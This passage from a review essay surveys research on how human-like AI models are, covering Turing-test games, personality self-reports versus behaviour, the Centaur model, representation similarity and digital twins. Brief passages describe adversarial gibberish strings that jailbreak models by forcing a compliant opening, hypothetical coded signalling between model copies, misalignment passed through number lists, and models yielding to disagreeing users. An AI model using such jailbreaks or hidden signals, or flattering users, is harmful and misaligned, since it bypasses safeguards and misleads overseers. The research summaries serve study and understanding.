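This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about experience work badly, but the two studies sorted their games differently, and how well such questions work depends heavily on which experience the judge asks about. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Almost anyone can describe being in love well enough to satisfy a stranger, but climbers know what another climber would say about being afraid on a rock face, and far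 fewer people have written about that.

Jones and Bergen's undergraduates had a similar advantage over the online workers, because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or where to have lunch. The undergraduates did better than the online workers with almost every kind of question, but GPT-4.5 with the persona still fooled them more than two-thirds of the time.

### What the judge contributes

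If interrogators couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from people, it would have won about half of its games. Its win rate of 73 per cent means that they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. According to Jones and Bergen, an interrogator compares each witness with a mental picture of how people behave and another of how AI behaves. GPT-4.5's shy teenager persona fitted the first picture better than many of the real witnesses did. Those people had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen suspect that they might have done as well if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

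In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) makes the judge's reaction central to his account of the Turing test. He compares the test to a television cooking competition, in which a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that everyone else would love, so the loser isn't necessarily a bad cook. He argues that it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges than whether it has passed the Turing test, because there is no one official test.

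Rapaport distinguishes two kinds of judge. A credulous judge is an ordinary person who has a friendly conversation and doesn't distinguish the machine from a human, either because the two seem alike or because the question never comes up. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for weaknesses and knows what intelligence is supposed to include. Rapaport concludes that the general public has clearly accepted language models as intelligent, but that incredulous judges mostly haven't.

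Jones and Bergen's interrogators fall between these types because they weren't experts, but they knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to identify it. Different judges can reward opposite qualities. An incredulous judge, as Rapaport describes one, compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human, so ignorance counts against it. In the three-party games, ignorance made a witness seem human. An expert testing for intelligence wants to know whether a machine is human-level, while an interrogator looking for the person wants to know whether it talks like one, and a machine could pass either test by behaving in a way that would fail the other.

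People can fail this kind of test too. Segersven and Henttonen describe another imitation game, in which second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. They had human traits but lacked complete command of the habits by which a group recognises its own members. Segersven and Henttonen think a Turing test measures a machine's command of such habits.

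Computer programs can also identify the human witness more often than human interrogators do. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on 557 of Jones and Bergen's games. The original interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of those games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical signs of machine-written text, in 89 per cent.

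The persona made people and Claude much less accurate but left GPTZero about as accurate as before. When the machine had no persona, people were right 69 per cent of the time and Claude 96 per cent. When it had one, those figures fell to 40 and 59 per cent. GPTZero had trouble only with ELIZA, which it identified in 59 per cent of games, while Claude identified it every time. The persona's slang and shyness made the machine harder to identify for judges who considered what a witness said and how a person would say it, but they didn't remove the statistical traces of a language model.

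Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges were newer than the witnesses, so their training data may have included text from those models. These judges may do less well against current models. But their scores show that one judge can easily spot a machine that another cannot tell from a person.

### What a witness has to keep up, and for how long

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, used the same 557 games to work out which features make a witness seem human. The interrogators' own explanations were inconsistent and often wrong, so the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare each pair of conversations and give its reasons. They condensed 2,735 reasons into 32 statements about how a witness writes. GPT-5 then rated every witness from 1 to 5 on each statement, and a simple statistical model learned how much weight to give each rating. Sixteen statements were enough to classify a witness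 correctly 77 per cent of the time. These are ten of them:

| Statement about the witness | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | +1.37 |
| Makes small typos and punctuates unevenly | +0.71 |
| Writes in lower case | +0.47 |
| Sometimes gets impatient and ends the chat quickly | +0.26 |
| Admits not knowing something | +0.12 |
| Gives concrete personal details | −0.19 |
| Uses playful humour | −0.31 |
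| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Makes niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

The score for a conversation is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by its weight, plus a constant. If a witness's rating for brevity rises from 2 to 5, the score goes up by 3 × 1.37, or about 4.1. The same rise in the rating for admitting ignorance adds less than 0.4.

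Several qualities that sound human have negative weights. The language models with a persona were told to use slang and draw on internet culture, and perhaps they overdid it, while the human witnesses were often curt. One of Jones and Bergen's interrogators complained that a witness "always asks question back", which fits the negative weight for follow-up questions. But the weights depend on one another, so natural phrasing wouldn't necessarily make a witness look artificial if nothing else changed.

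Hasan and colleagues then had various models write seven conversations for each of 1,800 invented medical patients, scored them all, and trained seven openly available models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. In one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, brevity changed most. Sixty-nine people later played doctors and chatted with pairs of chatbots that played patients, and Hasan and colleagues report that the training made a model more likely to seem human. This supports Jones and Bergen's claim that training could have the same effect as a prompt. By the mimicry argument, such training also makes a model's human manner weaker evidence of human traits.

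Most of the statements describe texting habits. Impatience and willingness to admit ignorance could be dispositions, but a witness only has to show them briefly. In the five-minute games, the median conversation contained eight messages, about four of them from the witness. At up to 300 characters each, the witness's messages would total at most about 200 words.

Jones and Bergen ran the fifteen-minute games to find out whether a model could still pass when the conversation was longer. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead, and both GPT-5 and Llama passed. Among online workers, Llama's win rate was 65 per cent in five minutes and 56 per cent in fifteen, while ELIZA's was 27 and then 17. These falls are consistent with extra time helping interrogators, but each is small enough to be due to chance. The median witness still wrote only about eleven messages, or 550 words at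 most. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only five questions on average because everyone was also answering another player's questions.

To pass tests of this length, a witness has to write casually, avoid showing off and keep one simple character consistent for a few hundred words. The tests don't require lasting curiosity, caution or ambition, because the witness faces only one kind of situation. Jones and Bergen propose games of an hour or several hours. An interrogator with that much time could return to an opinion the witness gave in the first few minutes, offer a good reason to abandon it, and see whether the witness changed its mind as a person with that character would.

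## Whether the likeness goes deeper than conversation

A witness can seem shy or curious for a few hundred words without having either trait. To find out whether someone has a trait, psychologists often compare their answers to a questionnaire with what they do afterwards. Researchers now do the same with language models.

### What models report and what they do

The most widely used personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is roughly a tendency to worry. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire to six pre-trained models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their scores varied less when the questions were repeated. The relationships between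 their scores were also more like those found in people. For example, higher neuroticism reliably went with lower self-control only after post-training.

On paper, post-training seems to produce something like a human personality. Han and colleagues next gave twelve post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed.

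Psychologists know roughly which traits go with which behaviour in people; extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in people, about what would be expected by chance. When the researchers told the models to play an agreeable character, their agreeableness scores rose sharply, but they gave in to the disagreeing user hardly any more often.

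This comparison may be too harsh, because the Big Five also predict particular actions poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Much of the same team therefore tried a different questionnaire in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), asking eleven models about their intentions and attitudes towards one specific behaviour. For example, a model rated "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully" instead of "I see myself as someone who is cautious". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

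When a model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the correlation between the two averaged 0.40 across the card game, the honesty task and the disagreement task. The Big Five traits still did not predict behavior. Of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 were significant, and chance alone would produce about 4.

However, when a model does the task in the same conversation, its earlier answers are still in the context, so it may play carefully only because careful play fits the text so far. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore moved the task to a separate conversation. Models' answers were then no longer linked to whether they gave in to a user, but were still linked to their stereotyped associations and, to some extent, their honesty. A model's stereotyped associations barely changed between conversations, while its tendency to give in was not stable at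 all.

The stereotyping better fits the usual definition of a trait, though no developer wanted it and the models' self-reports about it were misleading. Within a conversation, the stronger the intention to avoid bias in a model's self-report, the more stereotyped its associations were (a correlation of −0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and show it anyway. In people generally, though, self-reports and the results of such tests have a weak positive correlation.

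The models also differed widely. When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the same company made both. A finding about one model's self-knowledge is therefore a poor guide to another's.

People also disagree with one another, and a set of simulated people should disagree about as much. If half of all physicists strongly accepted a statement and half strongly rejected it, a model that always answered 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 would match their average but nobody's opinion. When Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5 impersonate physicists and philosophers, the average answers were close to the real ones, but the individual answers varied too little. On the same scale, the standard deviation was on average 14.7 points smaller for the simulated physicists than for the real ones,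 and 12.2 points smaller for the philosophers. Real answers to a statement were often spread across the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the simulated answers formed a bell shape.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the prompt described each physicist by only a few facts, such as field and years of research. Two people with the same career can disagree for reasons that the prompt left out, so a narrow spread is partly to be expected.

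### A model trained on human choices

Developers can also train a model to choose as people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, and created a model called Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. They left the original network unchanged and added a small set of adjustable numbers, 0.15 per cent as many as it already had.

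The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of the training. For each choice, they took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what the person did, then averaged the results, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Since e^(−0.44) is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the psychologists' models.

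Centaur's advantage held when the researchers changed the tasks. It did better than both rivals when a game about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and when a game with two options gained a third. It also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its extra training had included no logical reasoning.

Binz and colleagues also report a better match to human variety than Pizzochero and Dellaferrera found. In one learning game, some people repeat whatever earned a reward last time, while others plan ahead using what they know about the game. When Centaur played by itself, some runs resembled the first kind of player, some resembled the second, and others were a mixture of the two.

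Another test used four economic games, in which a player's earnings also depend on what the other player does. The task was to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent whose moves had matching overall statistics. Centaur predicted the people correctly 64 per cent of the time and the artificial agent only 35 per cent. The original study with human participants found a similar pattern. Centaur therefore seems to have learned something particular to people, at least in these games.

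Critics replied that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like that person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of two slot machines. Machine A pays out on 80 per cent of turns and B on 20 per cent, and after 50 turns the odds are swapped. Suppose a player chooses A for 55 turns, notices the change and chooses B for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 turns after the first. But if the program plays the game itself and starts with A, it will never switch to B.

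When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and some runs never adapted. Ordinary Llama was worse at predicting choices but played more like the simulated learner used for comparison. Because that learner was simulated, this result alone doesn't show that Centaur plays differently from people.

Two other tasks did use records of human behavior. In one, people explored unfamiliar options more when they had more turns left to use what they learned, but Centaur did not. In the other, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur, which had no training on this task, kept following the old rule or abandoned a correct one more often than people did.

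Binz and colleagues had used the same exploration game and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an overall measure of exploration, which a simulation can match without reproducing how people's choices change during the game. Namazova and colleagues instead tracked how often players chose the better option as the game went on.

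Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on information about the task. They took the four tasks on which it best matched people and either removed the instructions or replaced them with one to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. In two of them, it did so even when the researchers deleted everything except the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices.

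The false order is a less decisive test than it seems, because the text after it showed a participant who had not always pressed J, and a good predictor of that participant should have ignored the order. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions, which suggests that it used them. The result with only the choices left is harder to dismiss, because it shows how well a model can predict choices without understanding what a person is trying to do.

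Centaur can also be too good to be human-like. According to Science (2025), critics pointed out that it recalls more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. A model without human memory limits would be of little use to a psychologist studying those limits.

Even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't satisfy everyone. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the problem that a thinking system and an unthinking one can produce the same outputs, as Block's lookup table illustrates. It accuses Centaur's makers of assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people choose. It adds that such a model would probably fit any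 sufficiently regular data, even if people hadn't produced them.

These objections are strong against treating Centaur as an explanation of the mind, but they don't rule out using it as a stand-in for human participants. Namazova and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents worked with simulated participants supplied by Centaur, and the researchers then checked the resulting theories against ten experiments with people. According to the paper's title, such theories "can generalize to humans". If they do, Centaur's choices contain information about human choices, though Centaur may produce its choices by a quite different process.

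### Mistakes that people don't make

A system that worked as people do would presumably make the same kinds of mistakes. Marks and colleagues list several AI mistakes that don't look human. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Models have also miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" and given bizarre answers to slightly altered versions of famous riddles. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the sum was correct. It then began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, reversed itself in the next line and apologised.

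Some failures appear only when researchers provoke them. With access to a model's internal numbers, they can search for near-gibberish text that would not persuade a person but makes the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

Some of these mistakes are less foreign than they look. Children learning decimals may also say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, because 11 is more than 9. The mistake is strange in a system that can do advanced mathematics, though such unevenness is common in language models. Models probably miscount letters because of the way they divide words into pieces.

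Marks and colleagues explain all these cases as flawed portrayals of a human-like character. They imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct temperature, but either way the line is an attempt to portray the character. If the author had chosen the number to send a coded message to certain readers, the line would have a purpose outside the story. Only a case like the coded message would count against the persona selection model.

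They think a model miscounts letters because the network doesn't know the answer. Ignorance can't explain the trouble with 3 + 5, so they suggest that in this case the network has two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to easy yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because such questions look like tricks.

The meaningless strings work differently. Researchers choose them to make the reply open with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". After that opening, the most probable continuation is that of a character who complies. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting the story's author drunk.

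Since bad acting could excuse almost any mistake, researchers who wanted to refute the theory would need the equivalent of the coded message. For example, they might find that a model gave wrong digits when it could have given the right ones, that no character it was playing had a reason to do so, and that other copies of the model used the digits to coordinate. The lists of numbers that passed misalignment from one model to another come close to this, but the trace they carried was statistical and needn't serve any purpose.

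Smaller tests could refute each explanation separately. If the false start on 3 + 5 comes from how the network portrays the Assistant, a mathematics teacher in a story written by the same network shouldn't begin by saying "no". If the teacher does, the habit comes from the network and not the character. Similarly, a meaningless string should lose most of its effect if researchers prevent the reply from opening with agreement.

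### Whether models share a picture of the world

Brain scans offer a more direct comparison. Binz and colleagues used models' activations to predict the brain activity of 94 people scanned while playing a learning game. Centaur's activations predicted it better than Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. This shows that Centaur's activations and the brain activity contain some of the same information, but the model and the brain may process it differently. Two weather stations of different designs can likewise predict each other's readings because both respond to the same weather.

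Perhaps all capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways, because it is the same world. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if developers train them for different purposes or on different kinds of data, such as text and images.

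A representation here is a pattern of activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The axes of two models' spaces don't correspond, so researchers compare the distances between points within each space. If one model puts "dog" near "wolf" and far from "teapot", they check whether the other model does too. If the distances are similar for a great many items, the two models represent the relations between those items in a similar way.

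Such scores can mislead, because the size of the networks affects how similar they appear. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić recalibrated the measurements to allow for this, the evidence that models share the same overall arrangement of items became much weaker, but the models still placed the same items close together. They call this more limited claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Two models might both place wolves and foxes near dogs, and kettles and cups near teapots, but differ on whether animals as a group are closer to kitchenware or to vehicles.

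Even complete agreement among models wouldn't show that they resemble people, because they might agree on distinctions that people don't make. Connecting agreement to human likeness requires a further idea, the Universal Representation Hypothesis, which Pierucci and colleagues also describe. According to this hypothesis, features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If it is true, the local agreement is a more promising place to look for human likeness than whatever is peculiar to one model.

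### Distinctions without a human concept

Pierucci and colleagues explore the possibility that a model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. An unfamiliar idea doesn't qualify if people can form it from concepts they already have, as anyone who knows about women and fish can understand what a mermaid is.

In an example they invented, a single feature in a network responds to a deceptive promise, to a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, and to a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might say that all three upset an expectation. But the network might be using a narrower distinction that leaves out many other upset expectations, and people might have no concept for it.

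Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to show that there is room for such distinctions. They define a property as any division of a network's possible internal states into those that have it and those that don't. Each state can be in either group, so *N* states give 2^*N* properties. A tiny network with 1,000 possible states would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ properties, or about 10³⁰¹. There are only about 10¹⁴³ possible lines of a hundred letters and spaces, so hardly any of these properties could have a one-line description of its own.

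With finitely many states, a long enough list could still describe every property. With infinitely many states, which mathematicians often assume for convenience, some properties have no finite description. All finite descriptions can go into a single numbered list, but a theorem of Georg Cantor's implies that there are too many properties for any such list.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that such distinctions are possible. Nearly all of the 10³⁰¹ properties are arbitrary collections of states that don't affect what the network does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and count something as a representation only if the model reliably uses it. The same arithmetic applies to any device with a thousand states, including a simple electronic lock, so the number of properties alone is not evidence that a network has ideas beyond human understanding.

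Experiments would have to show whether any model uses such a distinction, and Pierucci and colleagues don't claim to have found a case. They present their catalogue of possible xeno-representations as hypothetical. They also discuss an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. They use the incident to show that a model's stated reasons may not reveal what guides its actions, but they warn against treating it as an example of a xeno-representation.

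Networks that work with smells are a partial precedent. People find many odours hard to describe in words, and one such network has learned a map of odours that predicts how several distantly related animal species respond to them. The precedent is only partial because people can recognise a smell without having a word for it, and because this network isn't a language model.

Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to look for real cases. Researchers would first have to find a structure that recurs reliably, then change it and observe specific effects on what the model does. The structure would be a candidate if every attempt to say what it meant remained weak or unstable. But researchers may fail to find the right concept only because they lack imagination, and someone could find a better description the next day. Pierucci and colleagues also list a feature that makes distant words share some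 detail of spelling. They say people can describe this feature completely, so it hardly fits their definition.

### Searching with human concepts

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, keep finding familiar behaviors such as refusal, flattery and deception. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens in a universe with so much room for them. They suggest that researchers find the familiar because they mostly search for what they can already name.

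The search for persona vectors, for instance, starts with a description of a trait in ordinary words. A probe, a small program that learns to read a property from a network's activations, needs examples that people have labelled. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but researchers usually judge a feature by whether they can give it a sensible name.

Suppose a network had 1,000 representations and people had concepts for only half of them. If the available methods found 90 per cent of the familiar ones and 5 per cent of the rest, researchers would find 450 familiar representations and 25 unfamiliar ones. About 95 per cent of what they found would be familiar, although the true share was 50 per cent. Finding mostly human concepts in a network is therefore weak evidence that most of its concepts are human.

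This doesn't cast doubt on the individual discoveries. If strengthening a feature makes a model more deceptive, the feature affects deception, however researchers found it. Pierucci and colleagues also expect a large overlap with human concepts, because models learn mainly from human writing. But a fitting name isn't enough to show that a feature affects what a model does. They cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features found by sparse autoencoders matched understandable patterns in the input but had little effect on what the network computed.

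A fairer estimate would come from choosing structures for their effect on the model's behaviour, before anyone tried to name them, and then counting how many of those structures people could explain. Another approach is to measure how much is lost when a network's activations are put into words. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations and then reconstructs them as closely as it can from the description alone. Whatever it can't reconstruct was left out of the description. The missing information might include distinctions that no human concept captures, but it might also be ordinary detail that a longer description would have included.

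## Whether an AI's traits are new or recombined from existing people

Suppose an AI is consistently patient, curious and a little vain. It might have these traits because it copies one person, or because it behaves like an average of many people. It might instead recombine existing traits, taking patience from one person, curiosity from another and vanity from a third to form a mixture that nobody has had before. More radically, it might also have a trait that no person has ever had.

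The difference affects how well people can predict what the AI will do. If it copies one person, that person's friends could say how it would behave. If it averages or recombines the traits of different people, psychologists could make a fair guess from what they know of each trait, though a less reliable one if the traits affect one another. If it has a trait that no human has had, they would have no record of how people with that trait behave.

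### How easily a combination can be new

The personality inventory used in *Who are you?* divides each of the Big Five traits into six facets, 30 in all. Assertiveness is a facet of extraversion, for example, and achievement-striving is a facet of conscientiousness. Suppose each facet has five levels, from very low to very high, and varies independently of the others. The number of possible profiles is then

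5³⁰ ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁰.

The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever lived. Even if no two of them had the same profile, they would account for only about one in eight billion possible profiles, so a profile picked at random would almost certainly be new.

A coarser description gives the opposite answer. Fifteen independent facets produce only about 31 billion profiles, so nearly four people have lived for each one. If people were scattered among the profiles at random, only about 2 per cent of profiles would never have occurred.

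| Description of a personality | Possible profiles | People who have ever lived, per profile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 traits, 5 levels | 3,125 | 37 million |
| 30 facets, 2 levels | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 109 |
| 15 facets, 5 levels | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 3.8 |
| 30 facets, 5 levels | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 1 for every 8 billion profiles |
| 30 facets, 17 levels | 8.2 × 10³⁶ | 1 for every 7 × 10²⁵ profiles |

The last row uses the inventory's actual scoring. Each facet has four questions scored from 1 to 5, so a facet score can take 17 values, from 4 to 20.

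The figure of 117 billion is rough because nobody counted births for most of history. If the true number were a tenth of that, a random profile with 30 facets at five levels each would still almost certainly be new, but with only 15 facets, about two-thirds of the possible profiles would never have occurred.

Facets of personality correlate, which is why psychologists group them into traits. If the six facets of each trait always had the same level, 30 facets would distinguish people no better than five traits do, and every profile would have belonged to millions of people. The actual correlations fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. So whether anyone has ever had a given personality depends on how finely we describe it and how strongly its facets correlate.

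Described in enough detail, every person is a new combination too. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs. Even without shuffling within chromosomes, one couple could have 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, genetically different children. Each child then picks up habits from relatives, teachers and friends. A girl with her grandmother's temper and her piano teacher's dry humour doesn't seem alien, so recombination alone doesn't make an AI unlike people.

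An AI would be stranger if it combined familiar traits that rarely occur together in people, such as constant worry and complete recklessness. Han and colleagues found that models' personality scores don't predict their behaviour the way people's scores do, which is a reason to look for such combinations.

### Copying one person

An exact copy of one person is the opposite extreme from a new combination of traits. A strong-form Turing test would require that no test in any circumstances could reliably tell an AI from the particular person it copies. No number of successful deceptions could prove that an AI had passed, because a better test might still tell the two apart. Existing experiments are far easier to pass.

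*Who are you?* describes the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, someone the interrogator knows and a person impersonating them. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions unrelated to it. In 30 rounds between groups of people who knew one another, interrogators identified the right person 17 times, about as often as they would have by guessing.

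The researchers then built a system to impersonate the paper's lead author. It had an archive of 434,085 messages that he had sent or received over about ten years, his scores on the 30 facets, his description of his own writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, a program found the 50 passages in the archive most similar to the current conversation and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the scores, style description and autobiography.

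Twenty of the author's friends played without knowing that an AI was involved. In 10 rounds, the system took the author's place while a friend tried to impersonate him, and interrogators chose the system as the real author 7 times. In another 20 rounds, the author himself played against the system, and interrogators chose him 13 times.

Neither result is distinguishable from chance. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. The usual standard of significance would have required 9 out of 10 or 15 out of 20. The results therefore don't establish whether the system imitates the author better than his friends can. The author was also holding two conversations at once in the rounds against the system, which may have made him seem less like himself.

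The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The system used the author's vocabulary but tended to overdo his habits. One friend noticed that it had opened three messages with the same greeting, and another that it used one of the author's favourite phrases too early in the conversation. It was also less assertive than he was. When a friend called it incompetent, it didn't respond, although the friend thought the author would have pushed back. This may be partly because its instructions told it to stay on topic.

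Whether an imitation of a person passes as genuine depends heavily on how well the judges know that person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five imitations of the volunteer, all from a small language model. Judges saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed with the five imitated answers and ranked all six by how likely each was to be genuine. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real answers. Seven friends of at least three years ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation.

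For example, the volunteer preferred big cities to small towns because they offer more people to meet. One imitation called it a tough question, praised something about both and asked what the other person thought. A stranger would think that reply sounded human, but a friend might know that the volunteer doesn't talk that way or has never wanted to live in a small town.

The imitations also failed in different ways. Further training on the messages captured the volunteer's style in daily chat, while looking up old messages did more to reproduce opinions and preferences. Systems that did both were the most convincing. Adding older messages made the replies more like the volunteer's real ones until the history reached about eight years. Guo and colleagues suggest that older messages may reflect outdated habits. If so, a perfect copy of a person at 20 might not convince friends who know that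 person at 30. The study used one volunteer, 12 judges and a small model, so it is a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

A larger project, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), tested AI copies, or "digital twins", of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and circumstances. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers and had it respond as that person in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The real people took part in the same studies.

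For each outcome, the researchers checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too. The correlation averaged 0.20. Squaring it gives 0.04, so the twins' answers typically accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences between people's answers.

The twins look better on a measure that gives credit for close answers, where they averaged 74.8 per cent. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin misses by one-sixth of the scale and its accuracy is 83 per cent. But random answers scored 62.9 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 73.4 per cent with no information about the person. Adding 14 facts such as age, education and political party raised this to 74.6 per cent, so hundreds of further answers added only 0.2 percentage points.

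The two measures can differ because twins can rank people correctly while getting their actual answers wrong. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each is off by one point. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are off by the same amount, but they correctly show which person feels less in control.

Peng and colleagues note that an earlier project, which built twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation. That project compared each person with their twin across many questions, whereas they compared many people with their twins on one question. A twin can score well on the earlier measure by giving the answers most people would give, but to score well on the later one it has to predict how people differ from each other.

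Switching to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, didn't help. The highest correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Better models may eventually make better copies. The researchers also tested only twins made from questionnaires, which may leave out much of what friends recognise in each other.

### The pull towards a common answer

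When a twin's answers differed from those of the person it was copying, they mostly erred towards the model's usual answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.25 from the person's and by 0.18 from those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Models converge similarly when nobody asks them to imitate anyone. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies per request from each model. They used another network to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of pairs of replies, with 1 as the highest score. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from different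 models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These scores don't show that models are more uniform than people, because Jiang and colleagues didn't collect people's replies to the same requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to one request will share a subject and some vocabulary. When they measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with clearly different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent also scored above 0.8. The method therefore explains part of the apparent uniformity, but not all of it, because pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

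Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues asked models for metaphors about time. Nearly all the models seemed to choose either a river or a weaver. In 750 new replies from 15 other models, 80.5 per cent used a river. A sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver each appeared in 18 per cent or less, and some replies offered several comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models have one favourite and many rarer choices. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested, so the example exaggerates how similar the models' answers generally are.

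Studies that do include people find that they vary more than models. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared people's answers on creativity tests with those of a group of models. The models' answers varied much less, even after the researchers allowed for similarities between related models. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), three models simulated the participants in a metaphor-writing experiment. When they wrote in English, every simulated group was more uniform than every human group. The simulated groups varied more when they used their native languages first, or when the researchers made the models' word choices more random, but neither change brought them up to the human range.

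Models' answers about feelings show the same pattern. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that most models answered more like one another than like the people they were meant to represent. The average correlation was 0.72 between the responses of different models and 0.47 between those of models and people. On a few subjects, such as self-esteem, the models' answers varied somewhat more.

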